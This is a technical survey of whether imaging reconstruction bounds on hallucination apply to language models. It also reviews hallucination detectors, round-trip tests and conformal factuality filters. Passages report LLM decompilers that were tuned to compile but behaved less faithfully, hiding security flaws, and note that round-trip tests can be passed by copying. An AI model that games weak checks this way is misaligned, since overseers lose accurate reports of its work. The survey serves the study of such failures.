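If a measurement can't establish whether an important detail is real, the remaining option is to measure again. In Hakim and colleagues' study, two patients' accelerated scans showed spots in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions.

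## Do the imaging bounds carry over to language models?

The imaging bounds carry over best when a known process has destroyed part of a text, as when a compiler turns source code into machine code. If the answer is in a document that the model can read, the bound is zero and every error is avoidable. For facts recalled from training, the bounds hold only in a weak form, and the existing bounds on language models are stronger. Iagaru and colleagues make none of these claims, because their paper doesn't discuss language models.

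### Translating the terms

| Imaging | Recall from training | Supplied document | Decompiling a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| True image | The facts of the world | What the document states | The source code |
| Measurement | The trained model | The document | The machine code |
| Forward model | People write about the world, and developers train a model on some of the text | None, since the model reads the document itself | The compiler |
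| Noise | False statements in the text, chance in training | None | Usually none |
| Realistic images | All plausible worlds | All plausible documents | All plausible programs |
| Distance | Share of questions with different answers | The same | Share of names that differ, or a difference in behavior |

For a birthday that never appeared in the training data, the feasible set (everything that could have produced the measurement) contains all 365 dates.

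Published work supports parts of this mapping. Kalai and Vempala treat the world as a random draw and calculate with its probabilities given the training data. Guo and Li model training as writing facts into a limited memory, and research on decompilation describes compiling as losing information. No published work seems to measure the feasible sets of such processes and apply the imaging theorems to them. The calculations for birthdays and program names, and the conclusions about the theorems, are therefore inferences that nobody has tested on a language model.

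### The nearest published attempts

Searches of research preprints found no paper that bounds errors in text by feasible sets or kernel sizes. *TIPS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of an ill-posed problem, one with no valid answer or several, to ambiguous or incomplete questions, but it gives no lower bound on errors. It treats a model's internal states for the words of a question as a cloud of points and measures how the points join into clusters and loops as a distance threshold grows. Seven such measurements detected ambiguous questions slightly better than earlier methods, with an average F1 of 78.6% against 75.5% on one data set. In *TIPS*, "diameter" means the size of this cloud, not the distance between possible answers.

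*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) states a bound on distortion, under which a model with finite capacity exceeds any given error tolerance on some sufficiently complex target. The paper's example of a hard request is to recite the third paragraph of page 78 of the novel *1984*. But the proof constructs the target after fixing the model, much as the diagonal argument does, so it doesn't show that any actual text is such a target.

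Anders Hansen, a co-author of the imaging papers, has also worked on AI that answers questions. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis and Hansen (2024) consider a system that always answers and, whenever it solves a problem, also solves every rewording of it. They prove that such a system must make mistakes, although a less consistent one could be right on the same problems. A consistent system that never answers incorrectly must therefore be able to say "I don't know". This result comes from computability theory, not reconstruction theory. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) uses it to argue for tests that reward abstaining, but doesn't apply it directly to language models, since the paper doesn't claim that current models are this consistent.

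### One birthday, 365 candidates

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. Let the distance between two dates be 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. This satisfies the triangle inequality, because if two dates differ, any third date differs from at least one of them. The feasible set has a diameter of 1, so by the imaging theorem the worst-case error is at least 1/2.

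That bound is correct but much too low, because any date the model gives is completely wrong in 364 of the 365 possible worlds. An error of 1/2 would require an answer halfway between two candidates, such as March 14 and September 2, and no such date exists by this measure. In the two-pixel scanner, a program could achieve the bound by answering with the gray average, which was halfway between the candidates.

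*On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* allows for this difference. Its theorem covers general distances, including a right-or-wrong distance on a finite list of answers. The best method's worst-case error is at least half the kernel size and at most the full kernel size. The paper illustrates the two extremes with a pair of points at −1 and 1 on a line. A method that may answer 0 has a worst-case error of 1, half the distance between the points. A method that has to choose one of the two points, like a model that has to name a date, has a worst-case error of 2, the full distance.

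The same is true of the average error. If all 365 dates are equally likely, two random draws differ with probability 364/365, so the average kernel size is 0.997. The average bound therefore places the best possible error rate between 0.499 and 0.997, and the true rate is at the top of that range.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the right figure without using a distance. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) applies it to a choice among M equally likely candidates. If a model's answer carries I bits of information about the truth, its error rate ε satisfies

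h(ε) + ε · log₂(M − 1) ≥ log₂ M − I

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). With 365 dates and no information, the smallest possible ε is 364/365.

The inequality is tight, meaning that some pattern of errors reaches it, but it can still be far too low in a particular case. Suppose the model knows only the month, which provides about 3.6 bits. The inequality then guarantees an error rate of at least 46%, although a guess within the right month is wrong 97% of the time. The bound is this low because it must also hold for a model with the same 3.6 bits that gives the exact date 54% of the time and a random wrong date otherwise. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies the same kind of bound to questions that require several facts at once, where a model can't avoid errors if it extracts too little information from its input.

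### Why abstaining escapes the bound

The imaging theorems become easier to apply if we write each date as a list of 365 numbers, with a 1 for that date and 0 elsewhere. We define the distance between two lists as half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Two different dates are again 1 apart, but a list of 365 zeros, which names no date, is 1/2 from every date. A blank answer therefore corresponds to the gray image. It achieves the bound, and a reader can see that it contains no information.

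The theorem that some hallucination is unavoidable applies only to methods with realistic output. A blank answer is not a possible birthday, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that abstains. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) similarly argues, without the geometry, that a model can avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know".

Whether an abstention counts as half an error depends on the test. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule with a confidence threshold t. Under this rule, an abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer and an error scores 1/(1 − t) points less, so an abstention counts as a fraction 1 − t of an error. At t = 0.5, which is equivalent to the AA-Omniscience net score, that fraction is 1/2.

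Above that threshold, the triangle inequality fails. At t = 0.9, "I don't know" is only 0.1 from each date, although the dates are 1 apart, so the worst-case penalty can fall to 0.1. If the test counts only false statements, abstaining carries no penalty and the lower bound disappears. Kalavasis and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never hallucinates because it outputs only "I am a language model". An imaging test would penalize such a program heavily because it counts missing details as errors too.

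A model could also return the whole feasible set by saying that the birthday is one of the 365 dates. Iagaru and colleagues' theorem on unavoidable hallucination doesn't apply to this reply, because the theorem requires the outputs for one measurement to be nearly identical. The bound of half the kernel size still applies, because the imaging papers judge a set of outputs by its worst member, which gives the list an error of 1. That rule makes sense for scans, because a doctor could act on any one of them. But a sentence can use "or" to join the candidates into a single true statement. This reply avoids both theorems only if the test scores the whole statement instead of its worst candidate.

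### Recall from training

The process that leads from the world to a trained model has two stages. First, people write about some facts and not others, and some of what they write is false. Nobody has a formula for this stage. Then developers train a model on part of the text. They have the code for this stage, but they can't run it on every possible world to find out which worlds would have produced the same model. So although the feasible set exists in principle, nobody can list its members or measure its diameter.

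Kalai and Vempala avoid the problem by using probabilities. Their proof fixes the training data, then weights every world that could have produced them by its probability. *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* weights its average error in the same way, and shows that the weights are Bayesian posterior probabilities. Kalai and Vempala's posterior is therefore an averaged feasible set, except that it starts from the training data instead of the finished model.

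Suppose 20% of users' questions concern birthdays missing from the training data. Let the distance between two worlds be the share of questions whose answers differ between them. Two possible worlds can differ on every missing birthday, so the diameter is 20% and the imaging bound is 10%. A model that always names a date would be wrong on almost 20% of all questions. For a calibrated model trained on enough text, the bound by Kalai and colleagues is close to 20%, provided the training text rarely contains "I don't know". The imaging bound doesn't require calibration, but it is only half as high.

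Training also loses information. In the earlier example for Guo and Li's theorem, with a million plausible non-facts per fact, an exact list takes 21.4 bits per fact. If the model has only 10 bits per fact, about 11.4 bits per fact are missing. For a thousand facts, roughly 2^11,400 different lists then share each state of the memory, on average. The lists that share a state form a feasible set, even though every fact was in the training data.

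Guo and Li set one penalty for errors on facts and another for errors on non-facts, instead of measuring the distance between such lists. This suits language models better because a distance can't treat a forgotten fact as less serious than an invented one. A distance is symmetric, so replacing A with B counts as much as replacing B with A.

### Answering from a supplied document

When the reference is a document that the model can read, the measurement is the same as the signal. The feasible set has one member, so its diameter and the lower bound are both zero. This agrees with Kalai and Vempala's view of supplied texts. Yet judges rejected about a quarter of the answers from even the best model in the second version of FACTS Grounding. Missing information can't explain those failures, so they must come from how the models use the document or from mistakes by the judges.

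The bound is zero only for what the document states. Suppose a leaflet says that a collector was born on 3/4/1799. A summary that repeats "3/4/1799" is faithful, but a reader can't tell from the leaflet whether the month is March or April, so either answer could be wrong. The ambiguous questions studied by Jiang and colleagues raise the same difficulty, but the missing information is what the user meant.

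The bound can also become positive if the reference changes. If a tester judges the answer against the world instead of the leaflet, the leaflet is only a partial and possibly false record of the truth. The same sentence can contain an avoidable faithfulness error or an unavoidable factuality error, depending on the reference.

### Recovering text from a known lossy process

A decompiler turns machine code back into readable source code. Security researchers use decompilers to study malware when they don't have the source. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) notes that compiled programs often lack variable names, function names, comments and much of the information about data types. *SoK* (2026) adds that compiling is many-to-one, meaning that different sources can produce the same machine code. The compiler is the forward model, and it is known exactly because anyone can run it.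 It is nonlinear, but the average bound of Gottschling and colleagues also covers nonlinear forward models.

Consider two small functions in the language C:

- `int area(int width, int height) { return width * height; }`
- `int cost(int price, int quantity) { return price * quantity; }`

Both functions compile to the same machine code once the compiler has removed the names. A decompiler that always restores `area` is therefore right about the first function and wrong about the second. This is a very simple case of the exact condition for hallucination that comes from imaging.

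The size of the error depends on how we measure distance. If we use the share of names that differ, the distance between the two functions is 1, because all three names differ. If these were the only possible sources, a decompiler could reduce its worst-case error to 2/3 by mixing them, for example as `area(width, quantity)`. With an even number of names, a mixture could reduce it to 1/2. Such a mixture is the counterpart of the gray image, but it is more misleading because it looks like a real function even though its names make no sense together.

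If we compare only what the functions do, their distance is 0, because both multiply two numbers. *SoK* describes the practical goal of decompilation as readable code that does the same thing as the original. A difference in names would then matter only for readability. The same machine code therefore has a kernel size of 0 or 1, depending on what its user needs.

Real decompilers produce both kinds of reply. In an example from *SK2Decompile* (2025), a decompiler based on a language model replaced the types `Table` and `Entry` with a generic structure called `_glist` and used placeholders such as `VAR_1` for variables. The placeholders work like abstentions, but an invented name such as `_glist` could mislead a reader.

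Counting names is harder in practice than in this example. *REBENCH* (2026) notes that decompilers often produce a different number of variables from the original, so there may be no natural way to pair the names. *REFORGE* (2026) describes how optimizing compilers merge functions or copy one into another, so a piece of machine code may have no single counterpart in the source.

Text compression is another case with a known forward model. In *When Less is More* (2026), one language model compresses a passage into a few lists of numbers and another model reconstructs the passage from them. Some passages contained deliberately altered facts, such as that Einstein was born in France. In a typical failure, the reconstruction replaced France with Germany. At fourfold compression, a LLaMA compressor with 90 billion parameters scored higher on word overlap than one with 1 billion (0.97 against 0.94).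 But it preserved enough information to answer only 71% of the questions about altered facts correctly, compared with 83% for the smaller one.

This experiment doesn't show that the errors were unavoidable. The compressed numbers for "France" and "Germany" may differ. If they do, the feasible set has one member and a better reconstruction model could recover the passage. Testing this would require compressing both versions and checking whether the results are distinguishable.

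Transcribing degraded speech falls between recall and decompilation, because the forward model is known only roughly. On a bad telephone line, "fifteen" and "fifty" may produce almost the same recording, so a transcriber who has to choose between them can't always be right. *Regularized Schrödinger Bridge via Distortion-Perception Perturbation for High-Fidelity Speech Enhancement* (2025) applies the tradeoff between accuracy and realism to cleaning up noisy recordings. But the method outputs audio, so the paper doesn't settle how the bounds apply to transcripts.

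### Is there a suitable distance between meanings?

The proofs rely on the triangle inequality, and several common ways of comparing texts violate it. One method represents each text as a direction and defines the distance between two texts as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their directions. For directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from the first to the second is 0.29, as is the distance from the second to the third, but the distance from the first to the third is 1, which is more than their sum. The angle itself satisfies the inequality.

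Counting contradictions fails for another reason. "Born in Europe" contradicts neither "born in Paris" nor "born in Lyme Regis", so its distance from both is 0, even though those two claims contradict each other. Under this measure, the bound doesn't constrain vague answers, just as it doesn't constrain "I don't know".

The number of word changes needed to turn one transcript into another satisfies the triangle inequality. Word error rate is not a distance, because it divides that number by the length of the reference, so swapping the two transcripts can change the result. For "I can rotate my neck" and "I can not rotate my neck", it is 1/5 or 1/6, depending on which sentence is the reference. Counting word changes is also a poor measure of meaning, since dropping "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence but counts as only one change.

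The most promising distance is the share of questions, from a fixed list, that two texts answer differently. It satisfies the triangle inequality if each text gives one definite answer to each question, and it lets the tester choose which details matter. *When Less is More* offers some support for this approach. Its questions revealed altered facts and reversed relationships, while BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, stayed between 0.995 and 0.998 for all the Qwen compressors at fourfold compression. However, the distance ignores anything the questions don't cover.

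### Rates, noise and realistic output

With a right-or-wrong distance, the worst-case bound is 1/2 whenever two answers are possible, however unlikely one of them is. Suppose that, given the evidence, March 14 has a 90% probability and March 15 has a 10% probability. The average kernel size is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the best possible error rate lies between 9% and 18%. Always answering March 14 gives an error rate of 10%. The average bound is far more informative here, but it requires probabilities that nobody can calculate for a real model's training data.

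A model that draws its answer at random with the same probabilities is wrong 18% of the time. Its answers as a group look exactly like the true ones, which is the kind of realism that Blau and Michaeli describe. As with squared error in images, this realism can at most double the smallest possible error. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities of the answers and m is the largest of them, then

1 − Σ pᵢ² ≤ 1 − m² = (1 − m)(1 + m) ≤ 2(1 − m)

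The left side is the error rate of the random draw, and 1 − m is the error rate of the best single answer. With 365 equally likely dates, realism does not raise the error rate, because no date is a better guess than another.

Bounded noise is the hardest assumption to keep for recall, because a scanner's readings may be slightly off but a document can be completely false. If any number of documents might be false, then every birthday is possible for everyone, even Einstein, and the theorem gives 1/2 for every question. Limiting the number of false documents, say to at most two per person, would restore the assumption. If five documents agreed on a date, at least three would be right and only that date would be possible. If only two documents mentioned the person, both could be false and all 365 dates would remain possible. No such limit holds for the web, so probabilities are more suitable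 than a fixed noise level.

Realistic output is easier to guarantee for short answers, such as dates, than for brain scans, because a program can reject any answer that isn't a valid date. It may be as hard to guarantee for a long biography as for a brain scan, because individually plausible sentences can contradict each other.

### A verdict on each theorem

For a supplied document, all the lower bounds on error are zero. The table gives the verdicts for the other two cases. "Fails" means that an assumption is false or impossible to check.

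| Imaging theorem | Recall from training | Known lossy process |
|---|---|---|
| The worst-case error is at least half the kernel size | Carries over with changes: the model must answer, and noise needs a limit | Carries over |
| The best average error is between half the average kernel size and all of it | Carries over with changes: a posterior replaces the feasible set | Carries over, given a sample of sources |
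| An invented detail changes the measurement by at most twice the noise | Fails | Carries over |
| No invented detail is larger than the kernel size | Fails | Carries over |
| Some hallucination is unavoidable | Carries over with changes: only for definite answers | Carries over with changes: only for definite answers |
| Being right about one signal means hallucinating on another | Fails | Carries over |
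| A data set gives a safe lower estimate of the diameter | Fails | Carries over |
| A stable method transfers false details | Carries over with changes | Carries over with changes |
| Realism costs accuracy | Carries over with changes: at most a doubling of the error rate | Carries over with changes: at most a doubling of the error rate |
| A perfectly realistic method has at least twice the inherent uncertainty | Fails | Fails |

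Four theorems fail for recall because they require calculating the measurement that a different world would have produced, which would mean retraining the model on that world's text. With a compiler, the same calculation takes seconds. To estimate a diameter, a researcher could compile many functions, group those with identical machine code and compare the names within each group.

The numerical bound in the theorem about stable methods does not carry over to language models, because a one-word change in a prompt can reverse the correct answer and prompts have no natural scale of small differences. A model that gives the same answer to two inputs with different correct answers is still wrong about at least one of them. The last theorem in the table, by Cohen and colleagues, does not carry over because entropy power describes the spread of continuous quantities such as brightness. For a finite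 list of answers, Fano's inequality can be used instead.

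## Which faithfulness checks carry over, and what methods are still missing?

The checks that developers run on reconstructed images don't rely on the theorems, so some of them may work for text even where the bounds fail. Four have a fairly close counterpart:

| Imaging check | Nearest check for text |
|---|---|
| Variation between reconstructions | Sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ |
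| Measurement consistency | Reverse the task and compare the result with the input |
| Detail replacement | Replace a claim with a rival and ask whether the source rules the rival out |
| Conformal range | Drop doubtful claims until few answers contain an error |

Entailment scoring also serves roughly the same purpose as the null-space map, because it separates claims that a document supports or contradicts from those it neither supports nor contradicts.

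### Sampling the answer again

A model that has learned a fact will usually repeat it, while an invented detail tends to change from one answer to the next. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this difference to look for errors without an outside source. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, then generated 20 more from the same prompt for each one. In one version, a language model judges whether each of the 20 supports a given sentence from the original passage. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 5 passages support a sentence and 15 don't, it scores 0.75.

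The method found errors better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did. But 73% of the sentences contained an error, so flagging every sentence would have been right 73% of the time. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same idea to single facts instead of whole sentences.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on short answers, has three steps:

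1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in their tests), letting chance pick the tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability of meaning c.

The full version calculates p(c) from the model's token probabilities. A simpler "discrete" version estimates it as the share of samples in each group, so it works with any chatbot, and it performed about as well.

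Suppose a model gives ten answers about when Mary Anning found the plesiosaur. Six mean 1823, three mean 1821 and one means 1811. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. A developer can choose a threshold above which the system declines to answer or runs a search.

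Such a detector is usually scored by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of the exact wording. The models are now obsolete, but the comparison shows that grouping answers by meaning helps.

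The grouping can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of a television service, some answers were "1 October 1998" and others only "1998". The method put them in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Long texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different things. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a shortcut that draws 25 new responses to the original prompt, classifies each as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and computes the entropy of these three classes. This shortcut seems to have a serious flaw. If none of the 25 responses mentions an invented detail, they all fall into the "neither"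 class and the entropy is zero, as if the detail were certain. The yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT would give the same detail the worst possible score.

### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same answers from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs over the four models, calculated from the published figures:

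| Detector | Questions | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Classifier trained on internal states (SAPLMA) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

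Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the original study. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question instead of ten, and their question sets include multiple-choice tests, for which grouping free-form answers by meaning is less useful. GPT-4o mini labeled the answers as correct or hallucinated, so its mistakes also lower the measured performance of every detector. These differences may explain part of the gap, but the token probabilities of a single answer still detected hallucinations better than semantic entropy in all four columns, and they take far less computation to obtain.

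SAPLMA did best or tied for best, but the comparison favors it because it learned from labeled answers to questions from the same datasets, while the other four detectors in the table need no labels. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, a similar classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. A hospital with thousands of labeled answers to its own questions might reasonably choose a trained classifier, but a general chatbot gets questions for which nobody has labeled answers.

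None of these detectors works well on summaries. A summarizer may add the same unsupported background to every sample, in which case the detectors find no disagreement. When the source document is available, it makes more sense to compare the summary with the document than with other summaries.

Two methods are meant to reduce the computation semantic entropy requires. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) replaces the usual calculation with a Bayesian estimate. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal states, which requires generating only one answer. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, these probes averaged 0.71 on questions, higher than semantic entropy, though results for individual models ranged from 0.65 to 0.81.

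### Errors that repeat

Sampling can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Ten wrong answers of "1811" have zero entropy, just like ten identical correct answers. The imaging check has the same weakness. Sampling can also miss a less consistent error, because if the model gives the same wrong answer 19 times in 20, ten samples can easily all agree.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call "confabulations" (Kim and colleagues use the word differently). They exclude consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of one small Llama model's hallucinations were identical in all ten samples.

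Post-training seems to make such errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their tuned versions about 22,000 factual questions. They called an error confident if the model gave the answer's tokens an average probability of at least 95%. Each base model made 38 to 104 confident errors, and each tuned model made 560 to 2,061. When the researchers drew ten more answers to those questions, the tuned models repeated the same false answer for 68% of their confident errors. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for base models and 0.51, barely better than chance, for tuned ones.

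That last figure is probably worse than typical. Confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of the tuned models' wrong answers, too few to cause such a large fall if the AUROC covers all answers. Farquhar and colleagues also tested tuned models and still got 0.79. One difference is that Huang and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature, which makes repeated answers more alike.

Examining the model's internal states may not help with these errors either. Huang and colleagues found that confident false answers formed in the last layers of the network, just as correct ones did, with no earlier sign of error. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that methods based on a fixed snapshot of the internal states fail on errors the model repeats. SAPLMA's good average performance is consistent with these findings because most errors are not of this kind.

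Developers can also change the model to make its errors easier to detect. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* trains a model to vary its answers when it is uncertain. Huang and colleagues limited how strongly preference training (post-training on pairs of better and worse answers) could favor one answer over another, which reduced confident errors in a Mistral model by up to 35% compared with the standard method. Neither approach removes every repeated error, and users who can't retrain the model have to compare its answers with a source.

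### Reversing the task

Measurement consistency carries over almost unchanged when the forward model is a program. For example, a tester can compile the source code a decompiler recovers and compare the result with the original machine code. Testers usually check whether the recovered program compiles, then run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. They don't usually require the machine code to match exactly, because small differences in wording or compiler settings can change it without changing what it does.

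Checking only that decompiled code compiles is a weak test. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) describes a function that fills a list with numbers starting at the list's size and rising by 2. The recovered version was readable and compiled, but running it showed that it calculated the numbers with the wrong formula. Huang, Liu and Chi (2026), in *Recompilation Is Not Enough*, repaired decompiled versions of 104 standard command-line programs. Of these, 91 compiled and passed the tests, 4 compiled but failed them, and 9 never compiled.

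Passing the tests is better evidence, but still incomplete. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) ran recovered functions on additional inputs in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*. Of the functions that had passed all the benchmark's tests, 4.9% behaved differently from the original, and for one system 13% did. This is unsurprising if a benchmark has few tests, because a function that gives the wrong result on 1% of inputs has a 90% chance of passing ten random tests.

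Optimizing for a weak check can also make the output less faithful. In the same study, language models cleaned up the output of Ghidra, a conventional decompiler. The strongest model raised the share of functions that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved like the original fell from 74% to 62%. For functions with publicly known security flaws, up to a tenth of the recovered versions no longer crashed as the original did. An analyst looking for the flaw in those versions would conclude that the program was safe.

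Even a perfect comparison can't detect errors in information the compiler removed. The functions `area` and `cost` from the earlier example compile to the same machine code, so either one passes the comparison, no matter which the programmer wrote.

Most text tasks have no program that can reverse them, so testers use another language model. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) has a model describe a piece of code in words, then has a model write code from the description and compares the result with the original. The paper notes that if the description contains the code itself, the model writing the code can copy it and get a perfect score. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) prevents similar copying in a test that turns algebraic expressions into word problems and back. A filter rejects any word problem that contains mathematical notation, and a computer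 algebra program checks whether the recovered expression is equivalent to the original.

Errors can also cancel out when the same model works in both directions. *M-GATE* (2026) tests translation by having a model translate English sentences into another language and back. Suppose a model treats the German word "bald", which means "soon", as if it meant "hairless". It translates "He is bald" as "Er ist bald" and then back into "He is bald", so the round trip reproduces the original sentence even though the German is wrong. A poor translation back into English can also make a good German sentence look bad. Using a different model for the return trip makes errors less likely to cancel out, unless both models make the same mistake.

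Round trips are least useful for summaries. A summary leaves things out on purpose, so nobody can reconstruct the full article from it, and a good short summary would score worse than a long one. An invented detail might hardly affect the score, because the reconstructed article could contain everything in the original plus the invention. Round trips are also impractical for checking facts that a model recalls from training.

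### Replacing a claim with a rival

Detail replacement asks whether a different detail would fit the measurement equally well. The same question works for a claim and a document. Take the invented museum leaflet about Mary Anning, which gives her year of birth and the price of her ammonites but not the date of the plesiosaur:

| Claim | Does the claim fit the leaflet? | Rival | Does the rival fit? | Result |
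|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1799 | Yes | Born in 1801 | No | The leaflet supports 1799 over 1801 |
| Found the plesiosaur in 1823 | Yes | Found it in 1821 | Yes | The leaflet doesn't settle the year |
| Charged sixpence | Yes | Charged a shilling | No | The leaflet supports sixpence over a shilling |
| Became a fellow of the Geological Society | No | Never became a fellow | Yes | The claim contradicts the leaflet |

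The year 1823 happens to be true, but a summarizer could have written 1821 and fitted the leaflet just as well.

A document entails a claim when it rules out every rival claim, so testing a single rival is weaker than testing entailment. Suppose a leaflet dates a find to "the early 1820s" and the claim being checked is 1823. Testing only the rival date 1835 would make 1823 look well supported, even though the leaflet is also consistent with 1821. Detail replacement in images has the same weakness. A program can automatically try many rival dates or numbers, but there is no natural list of rivals for a claim about someone's motives.

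The main advantage of scoring rival claims is that it tests the checker as well as the claim, which a single score can't do. Suppose an entailment classifier gives "1823" a support score of 0.90. If it also gives "1821" a score of 0.88, it is probably responding to how plausible the sentence sounds and not to the leaflet.

In a related experiment, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, took true claims from answers based on supplied reference texts and had GPT-5 nano rewrite some of them as plausible falsehoods. They kept a falsehood only if the model judged that it might have produced that claim itself. The scoring methods tested could not reliably separate these falsehoods from true claims, even with the reference text available. The researchers used the replacements to stress-test a filter, not to find out which details a text leaves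 open, so the experiment mainly shows that current checkers might give unreliable results if used for claim replacement. It gives little evidence of how well the procedure would work with a better checker.

### Dropping claims until a guarantee holds

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapt conformal prediction to text. Their method deletes the least certain claims from an answer and guarantees that

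P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted failure rate. It needs a set of n answers in which people have marked each claim as true or not.

A language model splits each answer into claims, and a scoring method gives every claim a confidence score. For each labeled answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that removes all false claims. If the false claim that Anning was a fellow scores 0.6, the threshold for that answer is just above 0.6, which also removes any true claims scoring 0.6 or less. The program then sorts the n thresholds and applies the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest to new answers, as in the error ranges for scans. With 50 labeled answers and α = 20%, this is the 41st smallest threshold, and the probability that it removes every false claim from a new answer is 41/51, or just over 80%.

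The guarantee holds even if the scores are random, but a bad scoring method deletes far more text. A stricter guarantee also requires more labeled answers. For α = 1%, the formula selects the 51st of 50 thresholds, which doesn't exist, so the program would have to delete everything. Avoiding this requires at least 99 labeled answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4's answers, using 50 from each of three datasets. They labeled the answers themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. They scored each claim by counting how many of five other answers to the same question contained it. For biographies, removing roughly half the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points, and for mathematics,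 removing only a tenth raised it by a similar amount. Because the labeled sets were so small, the share varied between random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

The deleted claims are often the reason for reading the text. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and his award nominations but kept the general description of his career. An answer that had listed four people named John Estes kept only the blues singer. A reader looking for one of the other three would learn nothing about that person, even if every remaining sentence were true.

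Repeated errors are a problem here too. If a false claim appears in all five of the other answers, it gets the highest score, so the filter can remove it only by removing the whole answer. If ten of the 50 labeled answers contain such an error, the 41st threshold comes from one of those ten, and at α = 20% the filter deletes every new answer in full.

An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. A filter that deleted 80% of answers completely and left a false claim in each of the others would therefore satisfy an 80% guarantee. Chen and colleagues propose also reporting the share of answers that aren't empty, the accuracy of those answers, and whether enough remains to answer the question. They found that filters with high targets were often of little use by these measures, and that small entailment classifiers matched or beat language models as scorers while using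 less than a hundredth of the computation.

### When the data shift

The guarantee assumes that new answers come from the same source as the labeled ones. Chen and colleagues broke this assumption by setting thresholds with labeled answers from GPT-4 and applying those thresholds to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, especially for high targets and for mathematics. The plausible falsehoods described earlier also caused a shortfall, which grew with their number. Adding enough falsehoods to the labeled data restored the guarantee, but the stricter threshold left many more answers empty.

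A developer who changes the model or the prompt may therefore need new labels. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also concludes that a shift requires recalibration. It adds that the method's premise fails if the search returns the wrong evidence, and that a higher threshold can't compensate for an unreliable scorer.

Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average, as it does for patients, so a filter can meet its overall target and still fail on most hard questions. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that, without strong assumptions, no finite set of labels can give an exact guarantee for each question.

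Several later methods offer guarantees only for groups of questions. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) introduced the main approach, which adjusts the threshold to the type of question. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) gives a separate guarantee for each group and warns that a valid filter may still keep very few claims. These methods require choosing the groups in advance and having enough labeled answers for each, so rare types of question remain the hardest to cover.

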